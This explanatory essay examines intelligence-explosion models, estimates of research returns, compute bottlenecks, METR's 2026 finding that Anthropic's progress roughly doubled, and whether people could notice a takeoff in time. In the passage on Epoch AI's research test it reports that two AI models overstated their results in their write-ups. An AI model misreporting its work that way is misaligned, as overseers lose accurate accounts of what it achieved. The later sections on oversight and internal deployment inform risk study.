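where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team works half as fast once the software is twice as good.

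While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more labour. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. *E* is then proportional to *A*, which gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

Each time software quality doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, and the harder ideas divide it by 2<sup>β</sup>. Chan and colleagues call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and keeps a constant pace if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, although the software still gets better.

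The ratio *r* is useful because researchers can try to estimate it from history. If research labour doubles once a year for a long time, software quality doubles *r* times a year. When *r* is above 1, software improves faster than research labour grows. Once AI does the research, labour grows as fast as the software, so labour growth speeds up, which speeds up software growth again.

Ord's paper uses a different quantity, the exponent on *A* in the formula for how much *A* rises per month. The paper also labels this *r*, but here it is *q* to avoid confusion. It equals 1 + λ − β. Both *r* and *q* pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. The value of *r* is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply, which depends on *q*. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, *r* is 1.2 and *q* is 1.05. Progress then accelerates, but each doubling of software quality raises the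 pace by only about 3.5%.

Most versions of the model describe a growing number of AI researchers rather than smarter ones, and Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. The difference could matter a lot, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would be fairly useless as researchers. Growth in intelligence is harder to measure, because how fast it appears can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, but Ord points out that the same progress looks exponential when measured by the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent.

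### Estimating the returns

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields start below it, at about 0.7 and 0.4.

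Paper counts are a crude measure. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision, so some of the work behind language models is counted under computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they used imply an *r* of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold, though this measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers.

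The historical evidence also comes from a period when companies greatly increased their chip purchases. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on those chips, in which case *r* would be lower if the supply stopped growing. Other omissions could make the true value of *r* higher. For example, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

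To turn *r* into a date, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. After those nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

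Progress reaches ten times its original speed at the end of the 17 months. The nine doublings in that period would have taken about 40 months at the original pace, so the total progress is a little more than three years' worth.

The calculation also relies on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work. Halving both λ and β would leave *r*, the returns to research effort, unchanged, but reaching ten times the original pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

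### Starting with a jump

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress starts at today's pace and accelerates only through the feedback loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, instead starts with a jump in that pace. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more chips. Davidson and Daniel Eth had already argued that automating AI research could cause one, and the newer paper estimates how large it would be.

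Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while the supply of chips stays the same. They then run many simulations of what happens next, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
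| Returns to research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The speed-up would be only eightfold for 900 times the labour because the new researchers would duplicate each other's work and have no extra chips for experiments. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast.

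The median for returns started as an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson and Houlden doubled it, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that come with larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. Each step is reasonable but partly a guess, and slightly different guesses would have put the median below 1.

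They conclude that the explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. For four months instead of a year, the chances are about 40% and 10%. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The 60% depends more on the initial jump in speed than on any later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from extra chips. If software improved eight times as fast for a year, even without accelerating further, it would make eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress. In their median case the acceleration is slight, since each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues also describe software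 improving roughly ten times as fast as today, but they reach that speed in a different way, so the two calculations support each other less than they seem to.

The scenario also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, check that the systems are safe or assess legal risks. The 60% chance therefore applies only if the company never pauses, and it is not evidence of whether the company could pause.

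The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* relies less on *r*. Its forecasters start with an AI that codes as well as the best humans, estimate how long people without AI help would take to build one that can do all AI research, and then adjust for how much AI would speed up the work. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects gives the time without AI help as maybe five years. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecasters expect the AI coder to speed up software progress fivefold and a superhuman AI researcher to speed it up 417-fold. At five times the normal pace, five years of work would take one year, or less if the pace rose along the way.

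This method uses particular milestones, which experts may find easier to judge than an abstract ratio. But the later speed-up is very hard to believe. At 417 times the normal pace, a year of research would take 21 hours, including any time spent waiting for a model to train. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than in the forecast's median scenario.

### Chips for experiments

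AIs that do research would still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running these AIs, running experiments and training new models as separate uses of computing power, any of which could become the bottleneck. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more AI researchers has less computing power left for their experiments.

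How much this slows progress depends on whether careful thinking can replace some of the experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits how much the other can help if σ is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

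They estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory results. The first model uses raw computing power as an input. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, companies used far more computing power per researcher, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. The second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, and the estimate is −0.10. σ can't meaningfully be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

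Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company splits its computing power between research and training, OpenAI's from 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes the number of large-scale experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing power. With a different calculation, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

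The disagreement is largely about whether experiments on small models can predict what will work on large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions of this kind, but it is unclear how far they can extend them. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. As a rough correction in the meantime, they estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, so growth in labour alone would have only a third of the effect. Their central estimates of *r* would then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop would fade.

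Software progress could speed up greatly even if chips are scarce. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This limit rules out an endless explosion, but it would still allow a year's software progress every 12 days. So even if chips are a bottleneck, society might not have time to respond.

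### Work that more researchers can't speed up

The growth model oddly implies that enough researchers can achieve any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers help, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, such as calculations in a training run that depend on earlier ones. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do and learn from each other's results.

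Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell describes three possibilities, depending on how fast those tools improve:

- They keep up with the growing workforce, and the ordinary model holds.
- They improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- They improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may then raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

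If Trammell is right, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed supply of chips, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But they also share biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination tools improve, although a company could start by giving the same problem to ever larger groups of AI agents and measuring what each group achieves in a fixed time.

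Work that AI can't do could also slow progress. If AI did 95% of the research instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, progress would be at most 20 times as fast. If people did only 1%, the maximum would be 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds this limit to the growth model by separating two effects of better AI. Better AI gets more research out of the same chips, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI has only the first effect. For example, if an AI can't tell which line of research is promising, running more copies of it won't change that.

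Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this problem, but they say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Those tasks matter for human involvement even if they are few. If a company still needed 50 people to choose its experiments, those people could see what was happening and refuse to go on.

A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and human experts may have little to teach systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI will have to produce training data of higher quality than anything people have written,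 and that this will slow an explosion without stopping it. Tom Reed, a sceptic interviewed by the AI news site Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, thinks the problem starts earlier, because AI needs data to master research. Some of the necessary skills, such as designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth pursuing, take real-world experience to learn.

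### The length of each round

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that progress would still accelerate even though major training runs take months, but less quickly, since a company would have to use some of its gains to shorten the runs. In its simulations, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Unless the inputs are extreme, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. Nobody knows how much of this delay companies could avoid by improving existing models instead of retraining.

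Ord shows that the length of each round also determines what kind of explosion is possible. In the growth model, any *r* above 1 leads to infinite progress by a particular date. No serious forecaster seems to expect that, but it shows how sharply progress accelerates in the equation. The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with its successor.

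If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a limited amount, so progress can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. By Ord's theorem, progress can become infinite by a given date only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an unlimited total. Enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, but if the rounds shorten quickly enough, even the same small gain each time will do.

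The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of their own computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, 1.5 and so on, and each round doubles an AI's capability. As in Christiano's example, the total time has a limit, and here it never exceeds 24 months. Now suppose training a new system always takes at least three months. The table shows when each round would end over three years.

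| Round | Ends in month, with no minimum | Ends in month, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 27 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 30 |
| 7 | 23.8 | 33 |
| 8 | 23.9 | 36 |

If rounds have no minimum length, the eighth lasts less than three days, and infinitely many more follow before the end of month 24. If each round must last at least three months, the company completes eight rounds in three years. Its AI is then 256 times as capable as at the start, and its capability keeps doubling every three months.

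The two columns are identical until month 21, so somebody who had watched the first three rounds closely couldn't tell from them whether the next year would bring four more rounds or an endless number. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions, people can't confirm or rule out this kind of explosion from the returns they have seen so far. They would need to know what limits the length of a round. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

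An AI agent can already rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the technology behind the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord thinks a likely pattern is that growth accelerates while rounds of improvement get shorter, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also warns that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking new systems may take increasing resources.

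Self-improvement wouldn't be safe just because it had to take some minimum amount of time. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, people would still face ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace every year.

### Days, months or years

These models give little support to a takeoff that lasts days. If getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it requires six years of progress at today's pace, doing it in a week would require progress more than 300 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to become even 30 times as fast as it is now without "a major paradigm shift".

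However, the models can't rule out a takeoff of days, because they extend past trends and don't account for unexpected discoveries. An AI might find a way to improve itself substantially without retraining, and a growth rate estimated from earlier years wouldn't predict that.

A takeoff of months is much easier to defend. At ten times today's pace, the same six years of progress would take about seven months. Reaching that pace requires that AI do essentially all the research and that small experiments reveal most of what large ones would. It doesn't require *r* to be well above 1, because a large enough initial jump would have much the same effect over so short a period. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, and it would probably still be one after accounting for the slowdown from retraining.

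If large experiments prove indispensable, or people are still needed for a substantial part of the work, the takeoff looks more likely to take years. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance that progress would not accelerate further after the initial jump. The six years of progress would take two years at three times today's pace, and most of six years at little more than today's pace.

All these periods start when AI takes over the research completely, but companies are automating it gradually, so part of the speed-up will come earlier. That gives people more time to see it happening. AI will also have found some of the easiest improvements before it takes over completely, which would make the final jump smaller.

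## How much AI research has sped up so far

Some of that gradual speed-up has probably happened already. The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR had a team inside the company for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

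METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and said that 1.3 times or three times the old pace wouldn't have been surprising. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with this conclusion.

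### What METR measured

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies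 do.

METR is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in computing power for training. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

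That 80% is hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted.

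In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra explains that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

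### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the unreleased models in METR's data rule out one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the same pace of progress before and after it. That reading is reasonable from Anthropic's public models alone. There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it matches a jump at Mythos quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

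The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still active after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace did not change this way in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company has sped up once, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one OpenAI had earlier.

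This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, even though AI agents in 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it. So a doubling that lasts a year isn't by itself a sign that AI is doing the research.

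METR could accept much of this, since it also thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The two disagree about what keeps Anthropic's pace high now. METR saw evidence on this that nostalgebraist couldn't, which is a reason to take its judgement seriously, but the 80% figure is still a guess.

### OpenAI's models and longer tasks

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast after February 2026, by about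 0.156 a year.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability show no matching change, so OpenAI's models may not be improving seven times as fast. Three METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

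The drop in loss may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Spud, a model finished around March 2026, would then have benefited from two years of human research all at once, and later models from a backlog of unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

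A third measure is the time horizon, which METR estimates by testing public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For public models, it was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If this trend continued, time horizons would reach a month of full-time work in about ten months.

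These tasks are still easier to grade than most research. In March, METR's *Notes* described a study of AI agents' code that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

### What AI does in the laboratory

People disagree about how to measure AI's contribution inside companies. At Anthropic, each engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double each researcher's productivity.

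Staff estimates are no easier to interpret. In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey that Anthropic used to argue that an earlier model posed little risk, finding that it had too few participants and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

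Anthropic also estimates that AI did 26% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real speedup could be larger, but the share alone isn't enough to calculate it.

The results look much worse when AI has to come up with the research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes, and the models had never seen the paper. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's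 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

The test covers a single discovery, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Most human teams with the same budget might not have found it either. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test closer to ordinary research, giving agents two questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' own researchers rejected both results.

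In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capability index.

Research could have doubled in pace despite these failures. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One of them said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. An AI can speed up a laboratory a lot by doing that kind of work while people still decide what to try and whether the results are good. So for now, the people at Anthropic still matter to the research, because the company can't easily go on without them.

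### Why doubling the pace takes so much

Cotra explains in three steps why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress.

AI progress comes from both better software and more chips. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If chips still contribute one, software has to contribute three to double the total to four. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

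Second, software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and computing power for experiments hasn't changed, progress is proportional to the square root of research labour. Tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce can't grow much faster than before, so AI has to provide a larger and larger boost to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary boost is about tenfold after several months. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company, which is different from giving each of them nine colleagues.

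Her figure is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match only weakly supports either. Her range is wide, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that the acceleration came mainly from reinforcement learning, the speedup for researchers could be much less than tenfold.

### A forecast that moved by more than a year

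METR's findings surprised professional AI forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project infer from METR's assessment that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. Their models had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

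They responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. The main forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to have. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything.

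They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods, most of which simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | When the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing research boost from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
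| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. If something unusual happened at Anthropic in late 2025, it would affect most of the table.

The earliest date deserves particular caution. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which the speed-up had already reached 1.7. This is sensible if the model is good and the result was just unlucky. But the model had given that result less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, in which case the few remaining simulations aren't a reliable guide to next year. Lifland and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Adding an estimate that AI's contribution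 was only 1.2-fold in May made the model's forecast later, because progress had then been accelerating less sharply than in many of the simulations.

The size of the revision is also a reason for caution. A group that works on this question full-time moved its central estimate by more than a year after one report, so another report could lead it to revise the estimate again, in either direction.

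### What researchers disagree about

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, mainly from leading companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and eventually does the whole job. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

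Their predictions diverged after that, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building, so the gap alone doesn't show which side is right. Participants also disagreed about when automation would happen and whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a response, although almost all favoured more transparency.

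Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it in-house and a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason given for keeping it in-house was to avoid helping competitors. Others thought companies would need the revenue from selling it. One professor expected that once AI could do complete research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove people from the process.

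The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take self-improving AI seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and found many of the participants through papers and workshops on the subject or contacts from an AI safety programme. They also finished the interviews before Anthropic's progress accelerated. Some participants had looked ahead to systems that could handle research projects of more than 40 hours, up from one or two hours at the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on some tasks, so the point where the participants' predictions diverge may be quite close.

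### How an explosion would look different

If a doubled pace of AI research lasts, people have half as long to respond to each new development. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising. Whether that happens depends on how much progress additional research effort yields, and a single doubling is weak evidence about that. AI could take over most of the coding, make research twice as fast, and then be unable to speed it up by a similar amount again.

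The clearest sign of a speed-up would be equal gains in capability taking less and less time while chips and staff grew no faster than before. METR's graph gives a rough idea of the scale. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on AECI, so ten points now take about four months, compared with about eight before October 2025. The table shows when future ten-point gains would arrive at the current pace, and when they would arrive in a hypothetical case where each gain takes three-quarters as long as the last.

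| Ten-point gain | Steady pace | Accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Second | Month 8 | Month 7 |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 9.3 |
| Fourth | Month 16 | Month 10.9 |

After the second gain, the two cases are only a month apart. That difference couldn't be told from noise, because METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means that gaining ten points might now take from about three months to more than five. The third or fourth gain would be much better evidence, but by then, in the accelerating case, the next gain would be little more than a month away.

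The index would also have to keep detecting progress as models improve. METR says Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see. The measurements would also have to include unreleased models, dated from when staff could start using them. Otherwise a company could appear to accelerate by releasing models more often, or appear to stall by keeping its best systems secret.

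Evidence that AI speeds up researchers more each year wouldn't be enough to show an intelligence explosion. Cotra argues that this speedup has to grow just to keep the pace of progress steady. If so, staff could truthfully report that AI made them 12 times as fast this year and 20 times as fast next year, even though the company's overall progress didn't accelerate.

Estimates of AI's effect on overall progress are more revealing. If AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, the extra progress due to AI more than tripled in six months. The start of an explosion would look like this, but so would the period when a company first hands its coding over to AI. Another assessment as thorough as METR's, in the spring of 2027, could begin to distinguish these explanations. If AI's effect were still around 1.7-fold, the case that an explosion is under way would be much weaker.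 If it were threefold or more, with no unusual growth in chips or staff, it would be hard to explain without an explosion.

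## Whether people could notice and respond in time

Another METR assessment could help show by spring whether an explosion is under way, but the answer would only help people who still had time to act on it. A fast takeoff would leave people no part in the outcome if it gave them less time than they need to notice, decide and act. Events since 2010 show how long these steps have taken.

### Noticing what happens inside a company

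An intelligence explosion would probably begin during internal deployment, when a company uses an AI system in-house, often before releasing it. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems that automate AI research work inside the company first. Software improvements can also feed back into the research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to produce. This feedback loop could therefore run for months without a new product, a new factory or anything else an outsider would see.

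When a company releases a system, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal use produces none of these signals. Internal use can also be riskier, because companies often relax a system's safeguards for their own staff and may let it do things that customers' copies can't, such as change experimental code or launch training runs.

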